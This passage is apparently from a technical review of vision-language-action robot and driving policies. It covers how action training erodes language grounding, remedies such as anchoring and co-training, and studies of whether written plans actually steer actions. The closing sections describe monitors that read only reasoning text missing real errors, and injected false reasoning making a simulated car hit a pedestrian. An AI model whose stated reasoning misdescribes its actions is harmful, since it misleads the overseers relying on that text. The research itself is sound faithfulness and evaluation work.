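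Redundant instructions therefore explain much of the policies' insensitivity to wording on LIBERO, but the policies still can't be relied on to follow instructions. LIBERO-CF shows that the habit of ignoring redundant words persists when the words are needed. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained *π0.5* on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and varied the number for the alternative tasks. Over four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two of each. The added variety helped a lot, but some of the gain may have come from learning the movements rather than from following the words.

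To find out why a policy seems to ignore instructions, an experimenter could train two copies of it from the same backbone, with equally many demonstrations of the same movements. In the first copy's training data, each scene would always come with the same task. In the second's, each scene would come with several tasks equally often, and the objects would change places. The experimenter would then test both copies on new scenes with several possible targets. If only the second followed the instructions, the cause would be redundant training data. If neither did, the cause would be the architecture or the training method, and if both did, it would be the benchmark's test scenes. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) takes a step in this direction by retraining policies on increasingly randomised scenes and scoring the grasp separately from the choice of object.

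The test scenes must vary the words and the layout together. The table shows where a robot would reach under each of three policies after practising on a scene with a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right.

| Instruction and layout | Follows the word | Always takes the red cup | Links each word to its old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red", red on the left | Left | Left | Left |
| "Blue", red on the left | Right | Left | Right |
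| "Red", red on the right | Right | Right | Left |
| "Blue", red on the right | Left | Right | Right |

If only the word changes, the policy that follows the word behaves the same as the one that links words to places, and if only the layout changes while the instruction stays "red", it behaves the same as the one that always takes the red cup. Linking words to places does happen in practice. Grant and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li which found that *π0* maps object names to the locations where demonstrations had placed them.

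### A test sequence

Tests of whether a policy uses the concept "blue cup" can be run in the following order, starting with the easiest and ending with those on the robot.

1. **Decode.** Train a linear probe to tell which cup the instruction names, using scenes that contain both cups so that the image can't give the answer away. Run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network for comparison. A failed probe doesn't end the inquiry, because the concept may not be linear.
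2. **Change the word.** Keep the scene fixed and use "red cup", "blue cup", a paraphrase, an absent object and no instruction. At this stage it is enough to compare the predicted actions. The paraphrase should change little and the other cup's name should change the target.
3. **Change the scene.** Swap the cups, move both to new places, and remove the one the robot practised with. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, also includes scenes where the correct response is to do nothing, which are worth copying.
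4. **Intervene.** Leave "red cup" in the instruction and replace the latents at those words with ones recorded for "blue cup", starting in the backbone's early layers. Compare this with a random edit of the same size and with an edit from an unrelated task. Leave the expert's last layers alone, since overwriting them only replays a movement. If the policy generates actions from noise, use the same noise in every run.
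5. **Run the robot in closed loop.** Let it act on fresh camera images until it finishes, because small errors can grow or correct themselves along the way. Record which object it approaches first as well as whether it succeeds, so that a missed grasp doesn't count as a misunderstood word. Use enough attempts for the risk involved. Even 50 attempts without a wrong choice are compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

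## How action training weakens language grounding, and what preserves it

A policy that follows language instructions may stop doing so after further training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations usually minimises only the error in the predicted movements. The network can therefore forget any distinction that is not needed to predict the demonstrated movements, and the training loss will not rise.

### How the action loss can overwrite a distinction

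A backbone with one layer is enough to show the effect. Let it turn an input $x$, which combines the image and the instruction, into a latent $h = Wx$. An action head reads the latent along a direction $v$ and should output the demonstrated movement $a$. The error is $e = v \cdot Wx - a$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, so one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\, e\, v x^{\top}$. The latent of any other input $x'$ then moves by

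$$\Delta h' = -\eta\, e\,(x \cdot x')\,v.$$

Training on $x$ therefore changes how the backbone encodes $x'$, and the change grows with the overlap between the two inputs. If a text readout detects the colour pink by computing $c \cdot h'$, its output shifts by $-\eta\, e\,(x \cdot x')(c \cdot v)$. A photograph of a pink mug overlaps heavily with one of a green mug, so the readout for pink can shift even if no demonstration included a request for anything pink. The loss does not contain $c$, so nothing in later training corrects the shift.

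The damage should be worst when the error is large and $v$ has no relation to what the backbone already encodes. Both conditions hold when developers attach a new action expert, because its weights start out random. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) attributes the weak instruction following of *π0* to the early gradients from its new action expert. In one test, *π0* grasped a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in the bin. A variant that generated actions with the backbone's own weights, and so had few new random ones, followed instructions better. That fits the explanation, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

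### The green and pink mugs

Training can also teach a policy to ignore a distinction it still represents. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLA on demonstrations of a single instruction, to pick up the green mug and place it on the plate. They then rearranged the objects and asked for a pink mug of the same shape. The arm picked up the green mug in 18 of 20 attempts. This error would look the same whether the policy had lost the distinction between the mugs or had learned to ignore it.

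The policy's behaviour alone can't establish Dalal and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning erased the backbone's grasp of colour. "Go to the named mug" and "go to the green mug" produce the same movement in every demonstration, so both rules give the same action loss. A policy that learned to go to the green mug would fail the test even if its latents still encoded pink perfectly.

Their remedy, Anchor-Align, keeps the backbone's latents close to those of the original model and also trains the backbone to name the direction of each movement. With the same demonstrations, none of which asked for the pink mug, the arm picked it up in all 20 attempts and got it onto the plate in 8. The demonstrations were therefore enough to teach a grasp that works for either mug.

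One plausible explanation is that the original backbone already combines the instruction with the image to encode the position of whichever object the instruction names. An action head that learns to use this position will go to the pink mug when the instruction changes to name it. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the backbone so that it always encodes the green mug's position, which predicts the demonstrations equally well. A colour probe on the latents before and after fine-tuning would show whether they had also lost the information about pink.

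In a companion test, Dalal and colleagues trained the robot to insert a wire into a red cable manager, then swapped in a green one and changed the instruction to match. Success was 10% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50% with Anchor-Align. This is weaker evidence about language grounding because the scene held only one cable manager. The robot had to cope with a new appearance, but it did not need the colour word to choose the target.

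### What fine-tuned models lose

Asking a backbone questions about pictures tests its knowledge without involving the arm. Dalal and colleagues used GQA, a set of questions about objects, their attributes and their positions. A VLA with a small backbone, built on a half-billion-parameter language model, lost 94% of its accuracy within 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Anchor-Align kept about 65% of the original accuracy.

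The latents also changed. Dalal and colleagues compared them with the original model's using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of latents from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and overall scale. For the text tokens, similarity fell with depth, to 0.34 in the last layer.

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Blind Your VLA* that action training weakens the grounding of some concepts more than others. In their test, a simulated robot faces several boards with pictures on them, and the instruction names one. A VLA has to put a carrot on that board, while an ordinary vision-language model has to say whether it sees the board and where. The table compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the model its developers started from.

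| Concept | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Number parity | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Laundry symbols | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Arrow direction | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Weather icons | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Public information signs | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Colour survived completely, and Kachaev and colleagues suggest this is because robot data contain colour cues that help with control, whereas weather icons and traffic signs hardly appear in them. This agrees with the derivation above, in which the action loss preserves only the features it uses. It also makes the "erased colour" reading of the mug test less certain. However, robot training as varied as OpenVLA's encourages the network to keep colours apart, while demonstrations that only ever name a green mug do not.

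However, the two columns measure different outputs. A policy that recognised the weather icon but put the carrot elsewhere would score the same as one that could not recognise it. Some of the drop may therefore come from concepts that the backbone kept but the policy did not use when choosing actions.

In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) also found a large gap in robot performance between two versions of NEO-VLA, their VLA with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. One was fine-tuned on actions alone, while the other was co-trained, meaning that it also kept training on tasks with images and text. The action-only model could no longer produce valid text. When trained in tidy scenes and tested in randomised ones on the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, it succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the co-trained model. The co-trained model also stayed within 1.5 points of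 its original score on five image-understanding tests.

Fan and colleagues conclude that preserved understanding makes control more robust. Co-training helped a great deal in this model, but grounding may not be the reason, because the extra images could also have made the policy less sensitive to clutter and lighting. On LIBERO-PRO, NEO-VLA succeeded 98.0% of the time with reworded instructions, but only 6.3% when the task changed and 3.0% when objects changed places. So a VLA co-trained during robot pretraining can still repeat practised tasks when instructed to do something else.

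### Why word-like neurons can survive

These losses seem to conflict with the finding that neurons with word-like value vectors are about as common in a version of *π0* as in PaliGemma, its original backbone. Differences in the studies' models and training recipes don't fully explain the conflict, because a closely related model shows both results. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested π0-FAST, which builds on PaliGemma and outputs actions as tokens. PaliGemma correctly answered 53.8% of the questions in VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, while π0-FAST answered only 9.9% correctly.

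To answer a question, a model needs more than intact value vectors. The right neurons also have to fire, later layers have to combine their outputs, and the last layer has to score a word above an action token. Training on actions can disrupt the later steps while leaving most of the value vectors unchanged. The CKA scores fit this account, since the latents changed most in the last layers. The captions that Aissi and colleagues elicited from *π0.5* fit it too. They included fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot", which suited the scene but did not form a description.

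A model can also score low because of the form of its answers. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA scored zero on most of a dozen tests of image understanding. On MMBench, a general test, it scored 0 in English and 43.0 in Chinese, while Prismatic scored 66.2 and 55.7. Lost knowledge alone is unlikely to explain that pattern, so at least some of the zeros probably mean that the model did not give an answer the test could recognise.

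Newly trained probes avoid this problem and show much smaller losses. Kachaev and colleagues trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's visual features to sort photographs into 100 categories. Accuracy was 79.9% before they fine-tuned the model on their own robot task and 77.5% afterwards. But OpenVLA had already been trained on a large robot dataset before the first measurement, so the comparison leaves out any losses from that earlier training. The categories were also mostly concrete things, whereas the largest losses in the carrot test were among symbols.

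Someone who wants to attach a safety check can train a new probe even if the model's text output is broken. Someone who wants to question the model in words needs that output to work. For the robot to obey a new instruction, the concept must affect its actions, and none of these measurements establishes that by itself.

### What each remedy protects

Developers have tried at least six ways to protect grounding. These methods apply at different points, and their drawbacks are hard to compare because each team measured its own system.

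| Remedy | What changes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the backbone | Only the action module learns | No added training cost, but the latents cannot adapt to the robot |
| Co-training | Image and text examples join the robot data | With blocked gradients as well: 95% more time per step, 5 GB more memory, 25,000 extra examples (Dalal and colleagues) |
| Knowledge insulation | The action expert's errors cannot change the backbone | About 20% more computation (Driess and colleagues) |
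| Actions as language | The model writes its movements as ordinary text | A median of 6.1 seconds per cycle of action generation (Hancock and colleagues) |
| Anchoring | A penalty keeps latents near those of a frozen copy | With direction labels as well: 28% more time per step, 0.7 GB more memory (Dalal and colleagues) |
| Merging | Developers rescale parts of the weight change after training | Up to 381,605 coefficients to optimise (Aissi and colleagues) |

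Freezing the backbone keeps every distinction it had, but the robot may need distinctions it lacks. Driess and colleagues had no success folding shirts with a frozen backbone. Kachaev and colleagues froze only OpenVLA's vision encoder, and success fell to between 1% and 5% in all 13 test conditions. They think the fixed features stopped matching the rest of the network as it changed.

NEO-VLA did much better, with 90.9% success on LIBERO with its backbone frozen and 95.3% after full fine-tuning. It has no separate vision encoder, so its action expert can read early backbone layers where fine spatial detail is still available. When Fan and colleagues restricted the expert to later layers of the frozen backbone, success dropped to 86.7%. Freezing is therefore more workable than the other results suggest, at least on LIBERO, where a policy can often succeed without using the instruction.

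**Co-training** supplies the correction missing from the derivation above. If the readout for pink starts to drift, a captioned picture of something pink produces an error that pushes it back. NEO-VLA's developers added such examples on every other training step and gave the loss on those examples a weight of 0.1. Driess and colleagues found co-training especially important when a robot had to move objects absent from its robot data.

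Co-training doesn't reliably preserve language grounding. *π0.5* was co-trained, yet it answered only 8.2% of the VQAv2 questions correctly when Aissi and colleagues tested it. It also scored low on most of Hancock and colleagues' tests.

**Knowledge insulation** blocks the action expert's gradients with a stop-gradient, as in *π*0.6*. The expert reads the backbone through attention layers, where its output is

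$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a.$$

Here $V_b$ and $V_a$ are vectors computed by the backbone and the expert, and the matrices $P$ contain the attention weights for each. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ passes its input forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when training computes weight updates. The attention weights are treated the same way. In the one-layer example, this removes the update to $W$ entirely.

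That alone would amount to freezing the backbone, so Driess and colleagues also train the backbone to predict the robot's actions as discrete tokens. This gives it a steadier training signal than a randomly initialized expert does. Needing fewer training steps offsets the extra computation, since *π0* took 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance on clearing a table.

Training on action tokens can still damage a model's language ability. π0-FAST, which has no action expert, lost most of its ability to answer questions. Yet Driess and colleagues report that their own π0-FAST model followed instructions well, which is further evidence that a model can follow instructions well even if it answers questions poorly.

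In a kitchen that the robot had not seen in training, blocking the gradients improved instruction following compared with *π0* and with an otherwise identical model without the block. Models co-trained on enough image-text data often followed instructions well without the block, so co-training could partly substitute for it. Driess and colleagues say their model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data.

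**Writing actions as language** removes the need for new outputs. Hancock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, to write a subtask, then a rough motion such as "move left", then the distances to move in ordinary numerals. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The model kept over 85% of its original performance on questions about images.

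To test whether the wording mattered, Hancock and colleagues trained a second copy that replaced the ten digits with ten tokens the model almost never uses. It retained about as much, so they attribute most of the retention to LoRA. LoRA can't be sufficient, though, because Dalal and colleagues' model lost 94% of its accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning that also used LoRA. Their backbone was far smaller and learned through a new action head instead of by predicting tokens, and either difference could explain the different results.

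The two models had similar knowledge, but the way they wrote actions affected how well they applied it. Hancock and colleagues asked each to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character whom neither model had learned to recognise from the robot data. The model that wrote actions in ordinary numerals succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, and the one that used rare tokens succeeded in 30%.

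The method has practical limits besides its speed. The robot could move its gripper in three directions but not rotate it, and the method relied on a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide when each subtask was finished.

**Anchoring** runs a frozen copy of the original backbone on the same images and instructions. It adds a penalty

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \text{mean}\,\big(H^{\text{trained}} - H^{\text{frozen}}\big)^2,$$

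averaged over all layers, all image and text tokens and all coordinates of their latents $H$. Unlike CKA, this penalty rises if the latents merely rotate. That is useful for ontology identification, because a probe fitted to the original model has a better chance of working on the fine-tuned one without refitting. Anchoring protects only what the original latents contained, so it offers no help with a concept such as grip force if captions never taught it.

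Kachaev and colleagues tried a related method, which aligns the middle layers of OpenVLA with the features of a separate vision model. It raised the score for colour from 0.69 to 0.82 and for shape from 0.40 to 0.48. Scores for arrows, traffic signs and weather icons did not improve. Kachaev and colleagues suspect that the robot data were too narrow to restore rarer concepts.

**Merging** repairs a model after the damage. Aissi and colleagues subtract the original weights of each layer from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into simple components by singular value decomposition. The merged weights are

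$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the size of component $k$, the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ give its directions, and $\alpha_k$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 0 gives the original model, and setting them all to 1 gives the robot policy. Aissi and colleagues choose the values by training on captions and robot actions together.

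For *π0.5*, this raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 8.2% to 48.7%, and success on three LIBERO suites stayed between 88% and 94%. Using one value of $\alpha$ for each whole layer restored much of the language ability, but the robot succeeded in less than 7% of attempts. With only the 16 largest components in each layer, the robot never succeeded, and it needed 1,024 to exceed 90% success. Aissi and colleagues infer that the changes needed for action are spread widely through the weights.

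All of these tests were in simulation, and Aissi and colleagues tested language and action separately. They also chose the coefficients to reproduce the old policy's actions. Even if the merged model could describe the pink mug, nothing in that procedure would make the arm reach for it.

### A comparison on one benchmark

Dalal and colleagues compared several remedies on harder variants of LIBERO's Spatial suite. The table gives success rates in per cent. Asterisks mark rival methods that they reimplemented on the same VLA they used for Anchor-Align.

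| Method | Reworded instruction | Changed objects | Swapped positions | LIBERO-Plus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.1 | 89.6 | 2.3 | 85.1 |
| Frozen backbone | 56.0 | 73.4 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Co-training with knowledge insulation* | 53.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 72.4 |
| MAPS* | 93.0 | 90.2 | 11.6 | 86.3 |
| LAP | 93.2 | 95.0 | 12.4 | 81.8 |
| Anchor-Align | 97.0 | 96.2 | 22.6 | 90.3 |

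MAPS penalises changes to the weights, more strictly in the vision layers than elsewhere. LAP trains a model to describe its upcoming movements in words.

The frozen backbone lost no knowledge, but it performed far worse on reworded instructions than the ordinary model, which had lost nearly all of its accuracy on GQA. Preserving a concept therefore does not ensure that a policy uses it. The ordinary model's 91.1% is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because policies often complete tasks in this suite without any instruction.

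Dalal and colleagues got the poor co-training result when they applied knowledge insulation to a small model learning one benchmark. They suggest that general questions about pictures may compete with the details of the task in that setting. Driess and colleagues designed the method for training on large mixtures of data. The poor result is a reason for caution about using the method for a short fine-tuning run, but it does not overturn the results that Driess and colleagues obtained on real robots.

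Restraining the weights worked less well than anchoring. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 61.0% across the three LIBERO-PRO tests. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth gave 55.8%, a smaller LoRA correction gave 60.0%, and the best of the five restraints that Dalal and colleagues tried gave 62.4%. Anchoring alone gave 68.1%, and adding the direction labels raised this to 71.9%.

Even Anchor-Align failed in more than three quarters of attempts when objects swapped positions. Its gain over ordinary fine-tuning held across five training runs, but the method leaves most of the memorised movements in place.

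### When the language and action outputs disagree

A co-trained VLA's answer to a question about its next movement can differ from the movement it then makes. Co-training typically applies the language loss to web images and the action loss to robot images. The two outputs share a backbone, but no training example requires them to agree about the same scene. For example, when the arm should move right, the action loss penalizes a movement to the left, but neither loss penalizes the model for answering "left".

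During LIBERO-PRO runs, Dalal and colleagues asked each model which of six directions the gripper should move next and compared the answer with the direction of the predicted action. The two matched 14.3% of the time for their co-trained model, 13.2% for MolmoAct, another co-trained VLA, and 16.8% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning. Random guessing would match about 17% of the time.

The ordinary model's last layer contained information about the direction of movement, but its language output did not use it. A linear probe on that layer identified the direction 86.0% of the time in familiar tasks. The probe's accuracy fell to 21.4% in a suite of tasks on which it had not been trained, so even the signal it could read was tied to particular scenes.

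Anchor-Align addresses the mismatch by converting each demonstrated movement into a word. If the gripper's largest average displacement over a chunk of actions is upwards, the label is "up", and the backbone is trained to predict that word from the same observation it uses to act. Agreement rose to 78.4%. Some of that increase is unsurprising because the model had been trained to name directions, but the test worded the question differently and bypassed the extra layer that had learned the labels.

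The meaning of the words mattered. Dalal and colleagues retrained the model with the labels scrambled, so that "right" stood for forward, and then with unrelated words such as "purple". The model could still have learned either code perfectly, but its average on LIBERO-PRO fell from 71.9% to 61.4% with scrambled labels and 63.3% with unrelated words. Both scores were below what anchoring achieved with no labels, presumably because the wrong words conflicted with associations the backbone already had.

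The two outputs can agree and still both point the wrong way. In Anchor-Align, runs with more agreement succeeded more often (correlation 0.51), but in the other three models the correlation was between −0.18 and 0.10. For those three, the VLA's answer about where it is about to move can't be used to check where the arm will go.

### More data and reinforcement learning

None of these experiments varies only the amount of robot data. The studies range from 50 demonstrations per task on Dalal and colleagues' single-arm robot to 2.2 million episodes in NEO-VLA's pretraining, but they also use different models and tests. The 94% loss on GQA came from training for longer on a fixed dataset, not from adding new demonstrations.

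In the nearest comparison, Driess and colleagues trained models on one robot's data and then on data from many robots. Their model with a gradient block cleared a table about equally well in both cases, but the model without it completed less of the task after training on the larger mixture. This suggests that more data can make training without the block worse, although the larger mixture also changed the variety of robots and tasks.

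The variety of demonstrations probably matters more than their number, because the rule "go to the green mug" would be just as accurate after a thousand more demonstrations with the green mug.

All of these comparisons fine-tune on demonstrations, so they also leave open how reinforcement learning after imitation affects language grounding. Developers already train VLAs on the models' own attempts, as *π*0.6* shows. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) describes a robot policy that learns by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its developers froze most of the language model's weights during the imitation stage to avoid losing semantic knowledge. That precaution is sensible, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge the reinforcement learning stage would have destroyed.

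The effect of reinforcement learning should depend on what is rewarded. If any mug on the plate counts as success, the policy can always take the green one and get full reward, so the colour word remains useless. If only the named mug counts, and the instructions name green and pink equally often, always taking the green one fails half the time. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy to use the colour word, but it would still not protect the weather icons.

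## Checking whether a written plan governs the system beneath it

A VLA's answer to a question about its next movement is a poor guide to that movement, partly because nothing passes the answer to the motors. Some robots write a plan before they act and feed it to the controller for the arm or steering, so the text can affect the action. The controller may still ignore the plan or give its words a different meaning than a reader would, and someone who reads only the plan can't tell whether either has happened.

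### What passes between planner and controller

SayCan's language model could only rank skills from a fixed list. In later systems the planner composes its own message, which can take several forms.

In *π0.5* the message is a sentence naming the next subtask. Kadam and Parsa describe two similar systems. In Hi Robot, one model turns open-ended requests and live corrections into subtasks for a separate *π0* controller. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 interleaves reasoning in ordinary language with its actions. An overseer of such a system can read its planned next step, and can stop the system or type a different subtask. The sentence doesn't give the object's position or the gripper's path, or show how the controller interprets the words.

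Other designs pass a learned vector from a slow model to a fast one. In GR00T N1, a slow vision-language model sends latent features to a fast action module, and the two are trained together. Helix, from the robot maker Figure, has a similar design. An overseer can see the instruction and the movement but can't read the vector that connects them. As with other latents, nothing ties the vector's coordinates to words. The vector can also be out of date. Lu, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *TacitVLA* that a fast controller may act on what the slow model produced for an earlier observation.

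Meta's Vision Language World Model (2025) writes sentences describing a series of actions and the change each should bring about, so an overseer can read the expected consequences as well as the intentions. For example, the action "pick up the cup" doesn't mention the coffee inside, but a predicted state might include "coffee has spilled on the desk". The overseer still can't see anything the sentences omit, including most of the geometry and force. The model outputs no motor commands, so a controller would still have to interpret each step. A planner can also score the predicted sentences, but this creates other problems.

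The World-Language-Action model combines a sentence with a vector. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis*, built a 2-billion-parameter backbone that writes a subtask. A set of 64 learned query tokens then reads the subtask together with the images and the instruction. Their outputs $h_t$ and the joint state $q_t$ are all that the action module receives:

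$$a_{t:t+n} = f_{\text{act}}(h_t, q_t).$$

During training, another module has to predict a future image from $h_t$, which adds physical detail to the vector. The robot can run without that module, taking about 40 milliseconds per decision. The overseer can read the subtask, but $h_t$ also depends directly on the images and could encode a movement that differs from the subtask.

### A correct sentence and the wrong cup

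Suppose someone tells a household robot that plans in written subgoals to clear the cups from a desk. The desk has a coffee mug and a straight-sided metal pot full of pens on it. The planner takes the camera image as input and writes "pick up the cup", which is correct because the mug is the only cup there.

The controller receives the sentence and the same image, but nearly every object called a cup in its demonstrations was a straight-sided tumbler, so it learned to respond to shape. If asked to rate how well each object fits the word "cup", the planner might give the mug 0.9 and the pen pot 0.1, while the controller's latents might score the mug 0.4 and the pot 0.7. The arm lifts the pot. The planner then detects a roughly cup-sized object in the gripper and writes "put the cup in the sink", so the arm puts the pot and its pens in the sink.

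The written record appears to show a success, but its second sentence is false. A monitor that compared each sentence with the camera image might have caught the mistake after the grasp, but one that read only the text could not have. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch between a written plan and the outcome of the actions the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap".

Putting both levels in one network, as *π0.5* does, should reduce the risk because the two levels share a backbone. It doesn't remove the risk, since the co-trained models that Dalal and colleagues tested also shared a backbone.

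An experimenter can test the controller's concept separately from the planner's by typing subgoals straight into the controller, in scenes that contain near misses such as the pen pot. If the typed subgoal is "pick up the cup" and the arm goes to the pot, the controller's concept is at fault, and better planning won't help.

### Editing the reasoning text

Embodied chain-of-thought trains a VLA to write out a plan, the current subtask, the next motion and the positions of objects before it acts. According to Kadam and Parsa, this raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points. The gain doesn't show that the robot follows the text, because learning to write it could by itself have improved the backbone's latents.

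*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests whether a system's actions depend on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. The researchers force an action after the first few steps and measure its distance from the action that follows the full text. A large distance suggests that the later steps matter, but it doesn't show that their meaning matters, since a network can also react to the length or layout of a text.

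Two teams edited the reasoning of the same manipulation policy, DeepThinkVLA, and came to nearly opposite conclusions. The policy writes a short text and then outputs ten actions. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced that text in 100 simulated episodes. The policy succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish, 91% with no text, and 91% when the edit reversed the chosen action ("grasp" became "release"). None of the differences was statistically significant, but a test of this size could have missed effects of up to about ten percentage points.

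When the policy wrote about grasping or releasing, its fingers then moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement are consistent with the text, because a robot can be planning to grasp a bowl for several seconds before its fingers close, but movement in the opposite direction is harder to reconcile with it.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning text or both. They ran 600 episodes per condition on LIBERO's Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task.

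| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and starting scenes. Supplying the right text raised success by 47.8 points and helped on all ten tasks, so the text does influence what this policy does. Success was still 38 points below normal, whereas the team had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15. Part of the gain may have come from removing the wrong text, because an instruction like "turn on the cream cheese box" still hints at the stove. The experiment didn't test a wrong instruction with an empty text, so it can't rule this out.

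The studies' results probably differ because the robot had different information available outside the text. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, and the image shows whether the gripper is holding something. Trinh and colleagues removed the goal from every input except the text. In their earlier runs, replacing names in the text lowered scores by 19.3 points on the Goal suite but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three, where the scene reveals more about the task. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its text to select an object when no other input identifies the right one, but the text seems to have little effect on when it closes its gripper.

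Other policies depend more on their text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which a policy called GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. They also report that when people corrected the text of the original embodied chain-of-thought policy, success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

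### Text that describes and text that steers

Driving models make it easier to separate agreement from influence, because a planned path is simple to measure. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the written intentions of the ORION model with its driving in simulation. The two agreed over 74–100% of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. The researchers then inserted a text that ORION had written before braking, and the predicted distance over the next three seconds shrank by 0.44 metres on average. It shrank by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words of that text, and by 0.85 metres when they used the word "depicts" repeated over and over.

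ORION's text therefore changes its driving, but not because of what the text means. The agreement must arise mostly because the text and the path both depend on the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, behaved differently. It writes a sentence that links a manoeuvre to its cause, and a separate action expert then produces the path. On an empty road, a false sentence about a stopped car made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. When a pedestrian was near the kerb, it always stopped without a false sentence, but hit the pedestrian in all four trials with a sentence describing the road as clear. The same sentence had no effect when a car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulated images were unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakened its vision and exaggerated the influence of the text.

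Tests on recorded real driving support that warning. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of each model's own text and subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing it. Alpamayo 1.5's path moved 14–19% as far as it did when they blanked the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the model's path on one scene did not change even with contradictory explanations. This is possible because the action expert attends to the images and the prompt as well as the reasoning, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes.

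Even a modest influence can be useful. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better words. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. On the 300 clips where the car had strayed furthest from the recorded path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The correction made each decision take about 81% longer. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about grasping from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task success rate stayed at about 78%.

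A model can follow its text in some respects while the text misdescribes what the model does in others. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases. Some mismatches may be harmless, because a car that nudges left on a road curving right can still end up to the right. Another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated side in 187 of 202 cases, but deleting its text affected its path more than most changes to the text's meaning did.

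An overseer would therefore do better with AutoVLA's text for predicting the car's actions and with Alpamayo 1.5's for correcting them by editing the text. Agreement scores measure how well the text predicts the action, but measuring how well it controls the action requires editing the text and checking how the action changes.

### Rewarding agreement

Developers have tried to train models so that their text and actions match. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which covers an earlier model in the same family, describes reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, a good path and consistency between the two. A large reasoning model graded the text, and the reasoning reward raised the average grade from 3.1 to 4.5. When the developers used only that reward, the text improved but the path got worse and matched the text less well.

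Rewarding consistency between the written plan and the system's behavior seems to help. Nguyen and colleagues found that edited text affected the newer Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as the public version of Alpamayo-R1. Alpamayo 1.5 had further reinforcement learning aimed at this consistency, but it also had a stronger backbone and more data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

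In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) broke agreement into five checks. The description must fit the scene, the justification must fit the description, the declared manoeuvre must fit the justification, and the path must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. They trained a critic to make these checks and rewarded a driving planner for passing them. After imitation alone, 27.7% of outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% when the reward covered only the path and 61.4% with the critic. The path's average error was 4.32 metres with the critic and 4.17 without it.

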